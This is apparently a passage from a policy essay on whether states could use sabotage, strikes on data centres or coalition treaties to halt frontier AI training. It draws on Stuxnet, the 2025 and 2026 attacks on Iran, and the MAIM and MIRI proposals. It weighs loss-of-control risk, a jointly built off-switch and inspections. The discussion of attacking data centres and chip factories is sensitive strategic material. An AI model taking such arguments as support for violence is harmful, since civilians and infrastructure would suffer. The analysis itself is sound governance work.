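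Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant without causing casualties or open war. Investigators and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. But Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on to enrich more uranium, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The worm also spread to computers in other countries.

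The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts thought Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. The Security Council never condemned it. This is an encouraging precedent for a government considering sabotage, because the attackers gained some time and suffered no obvious consequences. But a state could not rely on the same result if it wasn't sure it could hide its involvement, or if its target was a nuclear power.

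Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

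States were much more divided than in 1981. Israel said it had acted against an imminent threat, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. Russia and China condemned the strikes, while several Western governments supported Israel's right to defend itself or avoided the legal question. The council condemned nobody, but the United States could have vetoed any condemnation, so the lack of one is weak evidence about the law.

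Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's pre-emptive action against Iran. The comparison is fair but not reassuring. The 2025 attack damaged Iran's nuclear sites but also reduced what outsiders could see of them, and MAIM's first condition is visibility. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, which suggests that a state that uses force to control a technology may have to keep using it.

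All three targets belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, and their most important equipment could not be copied. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an AI model's weights can be copied, so a developer that stores them in three places still has the model if an enemy destroys two of the copies.

### Attacks on data centres in recent wars

A Russian missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion, according to Microsoft. Ukraine had changed its law shortly beforehand to let the government store data in commercial clouds. It moved much of its data to computers elsewhere in Europe, and the government kept working. A developer with enough warning could protect its model's weights in the same way, but would have far more trouble replacing tens of thousands of advanced chips.

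In March 2026, during the second war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers across the region, including banks and payment companies, lost cloud services. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

The Gulf attacks show that a state can put commercial data centres out of action, at least temporarily, with fairly cheap weapons. They also harmed Amazon's customers there, most of whom had no part in the war. Even in a lawful war, an attacker may target a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and must not cause excessive civilian harm. An attack on a site used only to train one model would be easier to justify than an attack on a cloud region that also supports hospitals, which is a good reason to keep AI training separate from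 such services.

We can learn little from either case about stopping frontier AI. No state is publicly known to have bombed a data centre to end a training run.

### Acting alone and acting through a coalition

Barnett and Scher compare a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects with one in which states build an off-switch together and then agree to halt. They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under sabotage threats, and both risks as low under an agreed halt. The comparison favours their preferred plan because it assumes that states manage to build the off-switch. The main advantage of sabotage threats is that they need much less cooperation.

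Acting alone is also faster. One government can decide in an afternoon, while a coalition has to share intelligence and persuade its most cautious member. But a government acting alone decides without partners to check its evidence, and its intelligence agencies may give it the answer it wants.

If a country had agreed by treaty not to train models above a certain size, training a larger one would be unlawful, and the other members could respond with countermeasures. The treaty would not automatically make bombing lawful, even if it included enforcement steps like those in MIRI's draft. Force against a country outside the treaty would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's approval.

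A treaty also makes it easier to choose an early red line. MIRI would move the line from automated research to making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can see years before anyone starts a recursion. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a single state might even force a halt to chip production as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to cooperate. The practical difficulty is that attacking Taiwan's factories would be an attack on Taiwan itself and would cripple electronics production worldwide, to prevent a danger that might still be years away.

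Joint action could also reduce the chance of retaliation. If a coalition's support cut that chance from 30% to 15% in the earlier example, the break-even probability would fall from 26% to 14%. The threat would be more credible, but the coalition would also find it worthwhile to attack on weaker evidence. Joint action could therefore make war more likely if the coalition doesn't also share inspections.

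Inspections, by contrast, reduce the pressure to attack. If inspectors inside a data centre told the coalition that a training run was months from completion, the 25% chance of being too late in the example would drop towards zero, and the coalition could negotiate first. States that can't yet agree on a halt, or on who may enforce one, could still reduce the risk of a panicked attack by letting each other's inspectors in.
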